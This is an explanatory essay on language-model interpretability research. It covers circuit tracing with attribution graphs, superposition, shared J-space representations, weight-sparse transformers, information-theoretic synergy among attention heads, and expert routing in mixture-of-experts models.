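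Each of the 46 tasks belongs to a single domain, so none was designed to test how domains combine. A suitable test would use questions that need two domains, such as whether someone who saw a glass fall believes it broke. Researchers would then have to cut the link from the physical-reasoning neurons to the social-reasoning neurons and check that each ability still works on its own.

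## Tracing the pathways between parts

Overwriting neurons doesn't show whether they calculated a result or only passed it on. To find out, researchers follow a signal through the model and describe what they find as a circuit, the set of parts, and pathways between them, that produces a given behaviour. In this section, the parts are mostly features, which are patterns of activity rather than physical components. A connection is a route by which one feature raises or lowers another's activity.

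### Why a neuron is a poor unit

A feature is a pattern of activity that represents something in the text, such as the state of Texas. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things rather than to a single feature. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons and using each neuron for many features.

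Two neurons, for example, can represent three features. Suppose feature A sets their activities to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87). A later part of the model can detect a feature by multiplying the two activities by that feature's own pair of numbers and adding the products. If only B is present, the result is 1 for B and −0.5 for A and C, so a part that sets negative results to zero will detect only B. This works well as long as the features rarely occur together. If B and C are both present, the activities add up to (−1, 0), and B and C each register at half strength.

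Removing the first neuron erases A completely, while B and C still register at about 0.75. An experimenter might conclude that this neuron represents only A, although it helps to represent all three features. Superposition can also make an ability that depends on one feature look widely distributed if the experimenter counts neurons instead of features.

### From features to a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic that uses features as the nodes of a circuit. The researchers train a replacement model, in which features replace the neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Training rewards the features for reproducing the original neurons' output and penalises them for being active too often. The largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small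 commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

They then calculate the edges, which are the connections between active features:

edge from feature s to feature t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The weight is the sum of all the direct routes from s to t, including those through attention heads. If a Texas feature has an activity of 3 and its weight to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" is 0.4, the edge is 1.2. The input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges, so the graph shows how much each earlier feature contributed. To make these sums exact, the researchers freeze the attention weights at their values for the prompt. They also add error nodes for any activity that the features don't reproduce.

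A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80 per cent of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so people group similar features by hand to produce a readable diagram. The diagram is a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by changing the activity of features in that model and checking whether the effects match the diagram.

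### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a prompt that breaks off just before naming the capital of the state where Dallas is. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes it with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas and capital-name features then both activate features that promote "Austin". The model also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

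The researchers inhibited each group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activity. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and Austin features but hardly affected those that promote naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened those that promote naming a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. The two branches therefore work separately until they meet.

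Next, the researchers changed the information that passes between the steps. They ran the model on the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. On the Dallas prompt, they then inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that are not US states also worked, though some swaps needed stronger activation.

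This is the test from the price example in which the experimenter keeps the link and inserts a record from a second table. The model gave the right capital for the inserted state, so the step that finds a capital uses whichever state reaches it. That is good evidence for the severed-link reading, because it shows that the answer depends on what passes between the steps. But the swap changes the Texas features themselves, and therefore everything they feed, instead of cutting the link. A stricter test would block only the Texas features' effect on the capital-finding step, then check that the model can still place Dallas in Texas and name the capital of Texas. Because of the shortcut, the model might keep answering "Austin" after such a cut.

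Some pathways connect different positions in the text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before that line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both and activated a feature for "green". This changed the model's prediction for the last word, but only when they did it at the line break. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

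Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining two partial results. One path estimates the size of the sum, roughly 92, and another finds its last digit, 5, which together give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for approximate size, the last-digit path did not change. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the very last layers. This supports the view that the ability to add, as a whole, lies in the connections between parts, although identifiable features carry each partial result.

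### What the graphs leave out

The replacement model is an imperfect copy. Its features miss 21.7 per cent of the neurons' output in Claude 3.5 Haiku, by a normalised measure of error, and 11.5 per cent in a smaller 18-layer model. With features in place of its neurons, the smaller model predicted the same next token on only half of the test prompts, which excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence. Error nodes make up the difference for any single prompt, but they have no incoming edges and no interpretation, so a pathway traced back to an error node stops there.

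A replacement model may reach the same answer as the original model by a different route. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested Anthropic's type of replacement model on a small logical network with a known circuit. The replacement could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps with the same output, and the usual penalty on active features encouraged this. Because this fault hides intermediate steps rather than inventing them, it casts little doubt on the Dallas result, which Anthropic also tested in the original model. However, a graph with no intermediate steps is weak evidence that the model takes none.

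Because attention is frozen, the graph also can't explain why a head attended to a position, only what information it carried from there to another position. In the price example, the graph could show the 80 moving from the table to the answer, but not how the model found row 5, and finding the right row is most of the skill of reading a table.

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their published examples come from the successes. If the method fails more often when an ability is spread over many features, those examples make circuits look more compact than they usually are.

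### A medium that many parts share

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied a pathway that many parts of a model seem to use. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that specialised processes in the brain exchange information by posting it to a shared workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

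The researchers measured how a small change to the residual stream at each layer affects a model's tendency to produce each token, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a direction in the stream for each token at each layer. The J-space, named after the Jacobian matrix used in the calculation, consists of the states formed by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the stream's activity. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it carries meaningful content from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the layers.

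Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and "spider" appears in its J-space although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the stream's strengths along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged, the model answered 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer, and that the swap didn't work only because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer.

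To test whether different operations use the same signal, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts that asked for a capital, a language or a continent. The same swap changed all three answers to the correct ones for China. But across 16 operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words, so the evidence for a shared format is much stronger for some concepts than for others.

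One experiment comes close to cutting a connection. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers recorded the model's full representation of the intermediate concept and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part, even though the outside part holds most of the representation's variance. When they swapped the outside part again but held the concept's J-space activity at its original value, the success rate fell to 6 per cent. This blocked the route through the J-space and left the rest of the signal in place, so most of the outside part's effect must have travelled by that route.

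The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Doing this across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, while scores on MMLU and on finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Accuracy on math word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text contained the intermediate results.

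This looks like a model that keeps its skills but can't combine them. Yet the same removal also dropped Sonnet 4.5 well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Anthropic's summary of the work lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space, but some trivia questions may require inference as well as recall. To settle whether the individual skills survive, researchers would have to remove the J-space and ask the two halves of each two-step question separately.

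### Whether a shared medium is a connection or a component

The J-space is a connection that many parts of the model share. It does no calculation of its own, but keeps "spider" available until another part of the model uses it to find the number of legs. It is also not a neuron, head, layer or expert. An advocate of the component view could still call it a component, since it is small and identifiable and removing it harms some abilities much more than others.

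Some components specialise in maintaining this connection. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1 per cent of attention heads in the relevant layers that best relay J-space content between positions. In one experiment, they inserted a concept into the model's activity and asked the model what it detected. The model named the concept in 54 per cent of trials with all heads intact and in 9 per cent without the relay heads. Removing random heads did not lower the rate. In ordinary text, removing the relay heads changed the most likely next token at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for random heads. These heads have an identifiable job, as the component view holds, but that job is to connect other parts.

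A shared medium also counts against the idea that every pair of skills needs its own link. If many parts can read "France" in the same format, a newly learned operation could use it without a new link to each part that might supply it. This would help explain how a model could learn composition as a general skill. But the J-space shows only which concepts are present, not how they relate. Finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" together doesn't show which belongs to which, and concepts without a one-token name may not show up clearly.

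### Measuring the edges themselves

An attribution graph describes one prompt. To find connections that hold across many prompts, researchers can calculate the fixed weight between two features in the replacement model. But a large weight is not enough to show a working connection. Millions of features share the residual stream, so features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference. When they listed the strongest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to features with no clear relation to games. The list made more sense after they also accounted for how strongly each pair was active together.

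Another approach is to train models with few connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training. The circuits they found for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in unrestricted (dense) models that predicted text about equally well. Each circuit could perform its task alone, and removing its nodes from the full model severely damaged performance.

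In such a model, researchers can study what a single weight between two neurons does. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set individual weights to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a rule describing those places. For instance, one weight in a model trained on children's stories affected predictions near words such as "called" and "shouted".

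To score a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere, then restored it only where it mattered according to the rule. For a good rule, this had to recover at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover no more than 25 per cent. The rule also had to apply to at most half of all tokens, and its score had to hold up on new text.

By this standard, 15.0 per cent of the non-zero weights tested in one sparse model and 9.6 per cent in another had a reliable description. The figures for two dense models were 1.5 and 0.4 per cent. The most useful comparison is between 9.6 and 1.5 per cent, because those two models have the same architecture and training text. About a quarter of the weights with large effects in the sparse models passed.

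These results show that a connection can be as specialised and as easy to locate as a component. An ability could therefore depend on connections without being spread across the whole network. But the rules describe when a weight matters, not what it does, and most weights failed the test even in the sparse models. The results also don't show that ordinary models contain connections this specialised and easy to locate, because training pushed the sparse models towards them. In a dense model, a single weight may be as poor a unit of analysis as a single neuron. Other work, including *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), breaks a network's weights into simpler pieces and looks for circuits among them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim caution that such pieces may reflect the method that produced them more than the model's own calculations.

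### What belongs to the nodes and what to the edges

An edge in an attribution graph is an activity multiplied by a weight, so its value can't be divided into a part due to each, but either can explain a difference between two answers. Replacing Texas with California changes the activity of some nodes but not the weights, so the nodes explain why the model outputs "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The weights explain why either state leads to its capital rather than its largest city.

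Some errors are easier to attribute to a connection between components than to the components themselves. Lindsey and colleagues found that, in a conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. In one case, the model recognised a researcher's name and then invented a paper by that person. The name was familiar, and the features for being unable to answer would have been appropriate. The mistake apparently came from the link between the two, because the familiar name suppressed those features even though the model didn't know the person's work.

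Attention forms connections that, unlike the weights, change from prompt to prompt. Attribution graphs show what passes along these connections but don't explain why they form. The graphs therefore probably understate the role of connections, especially in tasks like the price question, where the model must first determine which row of the table to connect to the answer.

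## Measuring information that parts carry only jointly

An attribution graph divides the credit for an answer among the features that led to it. Some information can't be divided this way, because two parts carry it together and neither carries any of it alone. In the price example with two possible prices and two possible instructions, knowing only the price or only the instruction gives no clue to whether the result is 96. The joint-information reading of the relational view concerns this kind of information, which information theory offers ways to measure. In this section, the parts are mostly attention heads and experts, and a connection is a statistical relation between their activities, which need not correspond to a route between them.

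### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

A bit is the amount of uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X; Y), is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It can show how much information two sources provide about a target in total, but not whether they provide the same information or different information.

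Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed dividing the total into four amounts, a method now known as partial information decomposition. Redundant information is available from either source, and each source may also have unique information that the other lacks. Synergistic information is available only from both together. For sources X1 and X2 and a target Y:

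I(X1, X2; Y) = redundant + unique to X1 + unique to X2 + synergistic

I(X1; Y) = redundant + unique to X1

I(X2; Y) = redundant + unique to X2

Researchers can calculate the three quantities on the left from the probabilities of each combination of values. That leaves three equations with four unknowns, so they need a separate definition of one unknown. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a common choice, minimum mutual information, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X1; Y) and I(X2; Y). Synergy is then the total minus the larger of the two, which is the information the pair provides about Y beyond what the more informative variable provides alone.

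Here are the results for three simple systems, in bits. In the first and third, X1 and X2 are independent fair bits. In the second, both are copies of one fair bit.

| Target Y | From X1 alone | From X2 alone | From both | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or: 1 if exactly one input is 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies: both inputs equal Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
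| AND: 1 if both inputs are 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the AND case, the target is 1 a quarter of the time, so its uncertainty is 0.25 × log2(4) + 0.75 × log2(4/3) = 0.81 bits. If X1 is 0, the target must be 0, but if X1 is 1, the target is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. On average, half a bit remains once X1 is known, so X1 provides 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits. X2 provides the same 0.31 bits, which count as redundant under the rule, and the remaining 0.50 bits are synergy.

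If the target is whether the price calculation gives 96, the problem is equivalent to an exclusive-or, with one bit of synergistic information and no other kind. If the target is instead the exact result (64, 96 or 144), the same parts and the same calculation give a total of 1.5 bits, of which 0.5 are redundant and 1.0 synergistic.

### How the definition changes the answer

Minimum mutual information compares the amount of information each source gives about the target, without checking whether it is the same information. Suppose the target is the price and the instruction written side by side. The two are independent and each supplies one bit, so one would expect two bits of unique information. The rule instead gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy.

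Williams and Beer's own measure takes the smaller contribution for each possible outcome and then averages them. It gives the same odd result here, and *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this result soon drew criticism. In other cases the two measures disagree. Suppose a price is 50, 80 or 120 with equal probability, one head signals only whether it is 50, and another signals only whether it is 120. Williams and Beer's measure gives 0.33 bits of synergy between the heads, and minimum mutual information gives 0.67.

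Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on the best one. Part of the difficulty is mathematical. The identity axiom would correct the odd result above by requiring that, when the target is a copy of two sources, their redundancy equals the information they share with each other. But *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that, in general, no measure can satisfy both this axiom and Williams and Beer's axioms while keeping every amount at or above zero.

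Riedl and Rosas work through the AND case with a privacy-based measure of synergy. It is the amount one could reveal about the target without revealing anything about either input separately. For example, one could reveal whether the inputs are equal, which rules out a target of 1 when they differ. The measure gives 0.31 bits of synergy, compared with 0.50 under minimum mutual information.

The three equations also provide a quantity that doesn't depend on how redundancy is defined:

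synergistic − redundant = I(X1, X2; Y) − I(X1; Y) − I(X2; Y)

For AND, this difference is 0.19 bits. If none of the amounts is negative, a positive difference guarantees some synergy. A negative one doesn't show whether there is any, because redundancy could simply be larger than synergy. A study of language models could report this difference alongside its estimates to show whether its findings depend on the definition.

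### A synergistic core in the middle layers

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) measured synergy between the attention heads of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and between the experts of DeepSeek V2 Lite. Each model wrote 100 tokens in response to each of 60 prompts, which ranged from correcting grammar to inventing a sport for Mars. At every token, the researchers recorded the length of each head's or expert's output vector.

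The study applies an extension of partial information decomposition to each pair of heads. The sources are the two lengths at one token, and the targets are the same two lengths at the next. Information can take four forms at each token: redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second, or synergistic. It can start in any form and end in any form, which makes 16 combinations. The researchers took synergy to be the information a pair carries jointly at both tokens, and redundancy to be the information each head carries separately at both. Their methods section gives Williams and Beer's measure of redundancy, but Riedl and Rosas report that the study used minimum mutual information. Both measures count independent information as redundant in the side-by-side example.

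The researchers then averaged each head's results over all the pairs that include it. They ranked the heads from lowest to highest by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. In a model with 1,000 heads, a head that ranks 900th for synergy and 300th for redundancy scores 600, which means its interactions are mostly synergistic compared with those of other heads.

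The middle layers had the highest scores in all the model families, while the early and late layers were relatively redundant. The researchers call the middle layers the synergistic core. They compare this pattern with one from a human brain study, which found more synergy in regions for complex thought than in regions for sensation and movement. In Pythia-1B, a model with published snapshots from its training, the pattern was absent at the earliest steps and emerged gradually, so the transformer design alone does not produce it.

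Three experiments tested whether the core matters to what the models do:

- Switching off heads or experts in order of synergy changed the models' next-token predictions more than switching them off in random order.
- Adding random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25 per cent of heads lowered scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, more than adding it to random heads. Noise in the most redundant heads did the least harm.
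- Training only the most synergistic half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reinforcement learning gave higher MATH scores than training a random half or the most redundant half. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

The paper reports the reinforcement learning result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs. The synergistic half outperformed random heads by a g of about 1.4 and redundant heads by 5.0. These figures don't show how many percentage points training gained. A g of 5.0 is an advantage of 2.5 points if runs of the same kind typically differ by half a point, and ten points if they differ by two. With only five runs per group, a g of 1.4 only just passes a standard test of significance.

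Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the contrast between the two kinds of training by citing evidence that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation while supervised training promotes memorisation. But the training data also differed, since the reinforcement learning runs used MATH's training problems and the supervised runs used a separate collection, OpenMathInstruct-2. Running both methods on the same problems would show whether the method caused the contrast.

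### What else could make the core look special

The core heads are mostly in the middle layers, which could matter for reasons unrelated to synergy. For example, a model has to work out intermediate concepts such as Texas after it reads the input and before it settles on an answer. For fine-tuning, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues chose the random heads regardless of rank, and they report no matching by layer in any of the experiments, so the random heads would be spread across the whole model. The redundant heads are a worse comparison because they are concentrated in the early and late layers. The g of 5.0 may largely reflect the difference between training the middle of a model and training its ends.

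A better experiment would compare the most and least synergistic heads within each layer. If perturbing the synergistic heads still did more damage and training them still helped more, their layer could not explain the difference. Supervised training showed no difference, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that middle layers are always the best ones to train. They could still be the best ones for reinforcement learning.

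The measurements also leave out much of what heads do, because they record only the length of a vector, which reveals little about its content. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, although a later layer could decode them as different prices. A head that carries 80 in one case and 50 in another might therefore produce the same recorded number. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that this signal is a simplification. Two heads' lengths can also be related because both heads respond to the same thing in the text, such as the end of a sentence, even if neither affects the other.

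Timing is another problem, because a model can take both steps of the Dallas question while processing a single token. The study measures how a pair of heads' activity at one token predicts the same pair's activity at the next. This may detect information that a model maintains over a passage, but it doesn't measure a result passing from an early layer to a later one within a single token. The prediction target is also the heads' future activity, not the correctness of the answer, so a pair could be highly synergistic without helping the model answer anything.

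The ranks are also relative. Some heads will rank as the most synergistic even in a model with almost no synergy, so the ranks show where synergy is highest but not how much there is.

Averaging over pairs misses information that only larger groups carry. For example, the exclusive-or of three fair bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Given any two of the bits, the result is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every pair has zero synergy about it, although all three bits together determine it. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) proved that common scores assigning a single number to each pair also fail on this example. Some scores are zero for every pair, and others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of plus or minus 0.25.

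Measuring every larger group is impractical because the number of quantities to calculate grows so quickly. There are four for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four and more than seven million for six. Pairs are a reasonable place to start, but a low pairwise score is poor evidence that a head works independently.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues expected that adding noise to redundant heads would do little damage, because redundancy makes a system robust. Redundancy does protect against the failure of a single head, but adding noise to the most redundant quarter of heads at once should disrupt many copies of the same information. The small effect suggests either that enough copies survive in other heads or that the information these heads share matters little for mathematics.

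### A core made of ranked components

A synergistic core seems to support the relational view directly, but it could also partly support the component view. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' method converts each pair's synergy into scores for individual heads, then uses those scores to choose which heads to damage or train. If the choice predicts what the model loses or learns, integration happens more in some components than in others.

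The support is limited, because a quarter or a half of all heads is not a small set. The experiments also didn't test whether damaging the core leaves other abilities intact. Unlike Han and colleagues' domain-specific neurons, the core may be needed for many tasks, as the super experts appear to be.

The experiments also don't separate the effects of the heads from the effects of the connections between them. Adding noise to a head disrupts everything it does, including what it does independently of other heads. To test a connection, researchers could choose two heads with high synergy and block only the effect that depends on both being active. If the model then failed on tasks that need two pieces of information but succeeded on tasks that need only one, this would show that the joint information affects the model's behaviour.

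### Removing every combination of ten heads

Aghilar and colleagues measured joint effects by intervening on the heads instead of recording their activity. They used GPT-2 small and a task in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified heads that help with this task. The researchers tested all 1,024 combinations of ten of these heads, each time replacing the output of the rest of the ten with its average.

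They measured how much restoring each head increased the model's preference for the right name, both with the other nine heads overwritten and with every possible subset of those nine intact. The table shows the effects for five of the heads in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Head 10.0 is head 0 in layer 10.

| Head | Role found in earlier work | Least favourable combination | Alone | Most favourable combination |
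|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | Copies a name to the answer | −0.25 | −0.24 | 0.78 |
| 9.9 | Copies a name to the answer | −0.27 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| 9.6 | Copies a name to the answer | −1.21 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 4.11 | Attends to the previous token | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.44 |
| 8.6 | Suppresses the repeated name | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.82 |

Heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11 have almost no useful effect alone but clearly help when combined with certain other heads, so testing each head alone would miss their contribution. Aghilar and colleagues call the difference between the last two columns the head's synergy, and the difference between "alone" and "least favourable" its redundancy. Both are differences in performance, not bits of information, so they are not directly comparable with the amounts in the synergistic core study.

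The same approach can distinguish pairs of heads that cooperate from pairs that can replace each other. A head that detects repeated patterns showed strong synergy with the heads that suppress the repeated name, averaging 0.38, and almost no redundancy. With a head that detects duplicate tokens, it showed redundancy of 0.23 and no synergy. It therefore seems that suppressing the repeated name depends on cooperation with the pattern-detecting head, and that the pattern-detecting and duplicate-token heads can partly substitute for each other.

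These results come closer than the synergistic core study to showing that joint effects matter, because the researchers changed the heads and observed the effect on the answer. However, each synergy score uses the most favourable of 512 combinations, and that combination may be far from how the intact model works. A simple chain could also produce a high score. If one head reads a price and a second head uses that price to work out the answer, restoring the second head helps only when the first is present. The chain depends on the connection between the two heads, but the second head's final output could contain the whole answer by itself.

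The experiment also began with ten heads that researchers had already linked to the task. Its results therefore support both views, because the ability depends on a small set of components, several of which contribute only in combination with others.

### Synergy as a criterion for emergence

Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system's parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters to the task. They argue that researchers should stop using the term just because a system does something surprising. The criterion would let researchers compare claims about attention heads, groups of agents, and teams of people and machines. It would also avoid the dispute over sudden jumps in performance, because it applies to a system of any size and doesn't depend on how performance changes as the system grows.

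One practical test chooses a summary of the whole system, V, and compares how well V predicts its own future with how well the parts predict it:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − sum over parts of I(part now; V later)

If Ψ is positive, V usually contains predictive information that the separate parts don't account for. A negative value is inconclusive, because the sum counts redundant information once for every part that carries it. For example, suppose V predicts one bit of its own future and ten parts all carry the same 0.3 bits. Then Ψ is 1 − 3 = −2, whether or not the parts also have synergy.

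The criterion is precise but easy to satisfy. An exclusive-or gate in a pocket calculator combines two inputs to produce one bit of synergy, so it qualifies as much as a language model does. Wimsatt's account faced the same difficulty, and a similar remedy is to report how much synergy a system has and in which abilities. Krakauer and colleagues' stricter sense of emergence would exclude the gate.

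Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine the choice of parts, target, timescale or measure of redundancy, and that each choice can change the result. If the price and the instruction are treated as a single part, for instance, their synergy disappears. They recommend justifying each choice in advance and repeating the analysis with alternatives. They also recommend comparison with shuffled data, because estimates from limited data tend to exaggerate mutual information, which can inflate synergy. They caution that synergy in recorded activity doesn't establish a cause, and that a statistical pattern involving many parts need not come from a mechanism that joins them all.

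Their own claim that the synergistic core is causally necessary for capabilities that require integration is too strong by those standards, because the perturbation experiments don't separate the effects of synergy from those of layer position. Their endorsement is also not independent, since Rosas is an author of both papers.

Some researchers would use simpler measures, such as mutual information, which need less data. Riedl and Rosas agree that these are useful but reply that they can't separate synergy from redundancy. Others prefer O-information, which estimates the balance between synergy and redundancy in large systems. However, one bit of each can cancel out, so a system with both can appear to have neither. A third group studies interactions with other tools, such as networks whose links join more than two parts. Riedl and Rosas regard these tools as complementary because they describe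 the structure of an interaction, not the type of information it carries about a target.

The last objection is that attention heads, groups of agents and human-AI teams are too different for one theory to explain. Riedl and Rosas answer that this is an empirical question, which the success or failure of their predictions will settle. That is fair, but the same equation can fit all three systems even if their mechanisms differ, so the most persuasive evidence would be predictions drawn from one kind of system that hold in another.

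### Predictions that nobody has tested

Riedl and Rosas offer five conjectures and propose tests for each. None has been tested yet, although they cite partial support. The first concerns grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data. They predict that the network's internal information will shift abruptly from mostly redundant to mostly synergistic at that moment. A smooth shift that follows training accuracy would count against this prediction.

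They also suggest that writing out intermediate steps reduces how much a model must integrate at once. A model trained to reason in writing should then show less synergy at each token than an ordinary model. The J-space experiments with written-out steps fit this idea but didn't measure synergy. Another conjecture is that models do worse when a user spreads instructions over several messages because the split disrupts information that the model must use jointly. The fifth conjecture is that reasoning about other people's beliefs draws on the synergistic core.

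The remaining conjecture bears most directly on the relational view. Language models can pass hard exams yet fail simple puzzles, and Riedl and Rosas suggest that they fail when the answer depends on considering several facts together. Their example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car wash is close enough to walk to, but the car has to be there to be washed. They predict that accuracy will fall as this dependence increases, even among tasks that people find equally difficult. To test this, researchers would first have to decide what counts as a separate fact in each task, and that decision would affect how much synergy they found.

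## Models built from separate expert modules

Measuring synergy requires choosing the parts first, and an ordinary transformer can be divided in more than one way. Mixture-of-experts models, which have experts and a router, are already divided into modules, so they seem to offer a direct test. If abilities belong to components, individual experts should have recognisable jobs. Sending tokens through a different combination of the same experts should change what the model can do if abilities depend on connections. In this section, the parts are experts and the neurons inside them. A connection is a token's route, meaning which experts process it at each layer and how much weight each one gets.

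### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

In the standard design, which Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, set out, the router multiplies the token's list of numbers, x, by a table of learned weights to give each expert i a score, s_i. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores, converts those scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to mix the experts' outputs:

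g_i = exp(s_i) / (sum of exp(s_j) over the selected experts)

layer output = sum of g_i × E_i(x) over the selected experts

E_i(x) is the output of expert i. If the router selects two experts with scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The model doesn't run the other experts on that token, so it needs less computation than its size suggests. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per token, so only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters are active at a time. At each layer, the router can choose from about 1.4 trillion sets of eight.

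This design is a less direct test than it seems. Experts in the same layer work in parallel without receiving one another's outputs, and the layer adds up their results, so choosing a route within a layer is closer to choosing parts than to connecting them. One expert can affect another only in a later layer, through the residual stream. Training also shapes the router and the experts together, so each expert has adapted to the tokens it usually gets. The model is therefore still an evolved system in Wimsatt's terms, although it looks like a composed one.

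### How few experts do most of the work

Engineers usually let training determine what each expert does. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, tested whether experts divide text by subject, as many had expected, with some for mathematics and others for law. They studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, sorting the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam into nine domains and listing the top experts for each domain at each layer. On average, 87 per cent of the experts listed for either of two domains were listed for both. In nine example layers, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received between 30 and 71 per cent of the routing weight across all domains.

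The researchers then blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and shared its weight among the other experts. Correct answers fell from 39 per cent to 12 per cent for an early layer, 9 per cent for a middle one and 3 per cent for a late one. Unanswered questions rose from 3 per cent to between 36 and 38 per cent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare this with blocking random experts, so the loss may not be specific to the committee.

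The losses also look more like a breakdown in answering than a loss of knowledge. With the late committee blocked, only about 5 per cent of the model's answers were correct, whereas random guessing among MMLU's four options would get 25 per cent right. Like the super experts, the committee may support processing that every subject needs. Its membership also depends on the model's settings, since only 39 per cent of the original committee remained when the researchers reduced the number of experts OLMoE uses per token from eight to six.

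In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) report even stronger concentration in DeepSeekMoE, which uses six of its 64 routed experts per token, plus two shared experts that process every token. Keeping only the highest-weighted routed expert raised perplexity by just 5 per cent. The hidden state also stayed close to the one produced with all six, with a cosine similarity as high as 0.95 in some layers, where 1 means the same direction.

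The cosine similarity is weak evidence because both hidden states include the same residual stream. If the stream has length 10, and the single expert and the six-expert mixture each add a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the stream and to the other's addition, the similarity is still 100/101, or about 0.99. The perplexity result is better evidence that, on average, the other five experts add little to the first.

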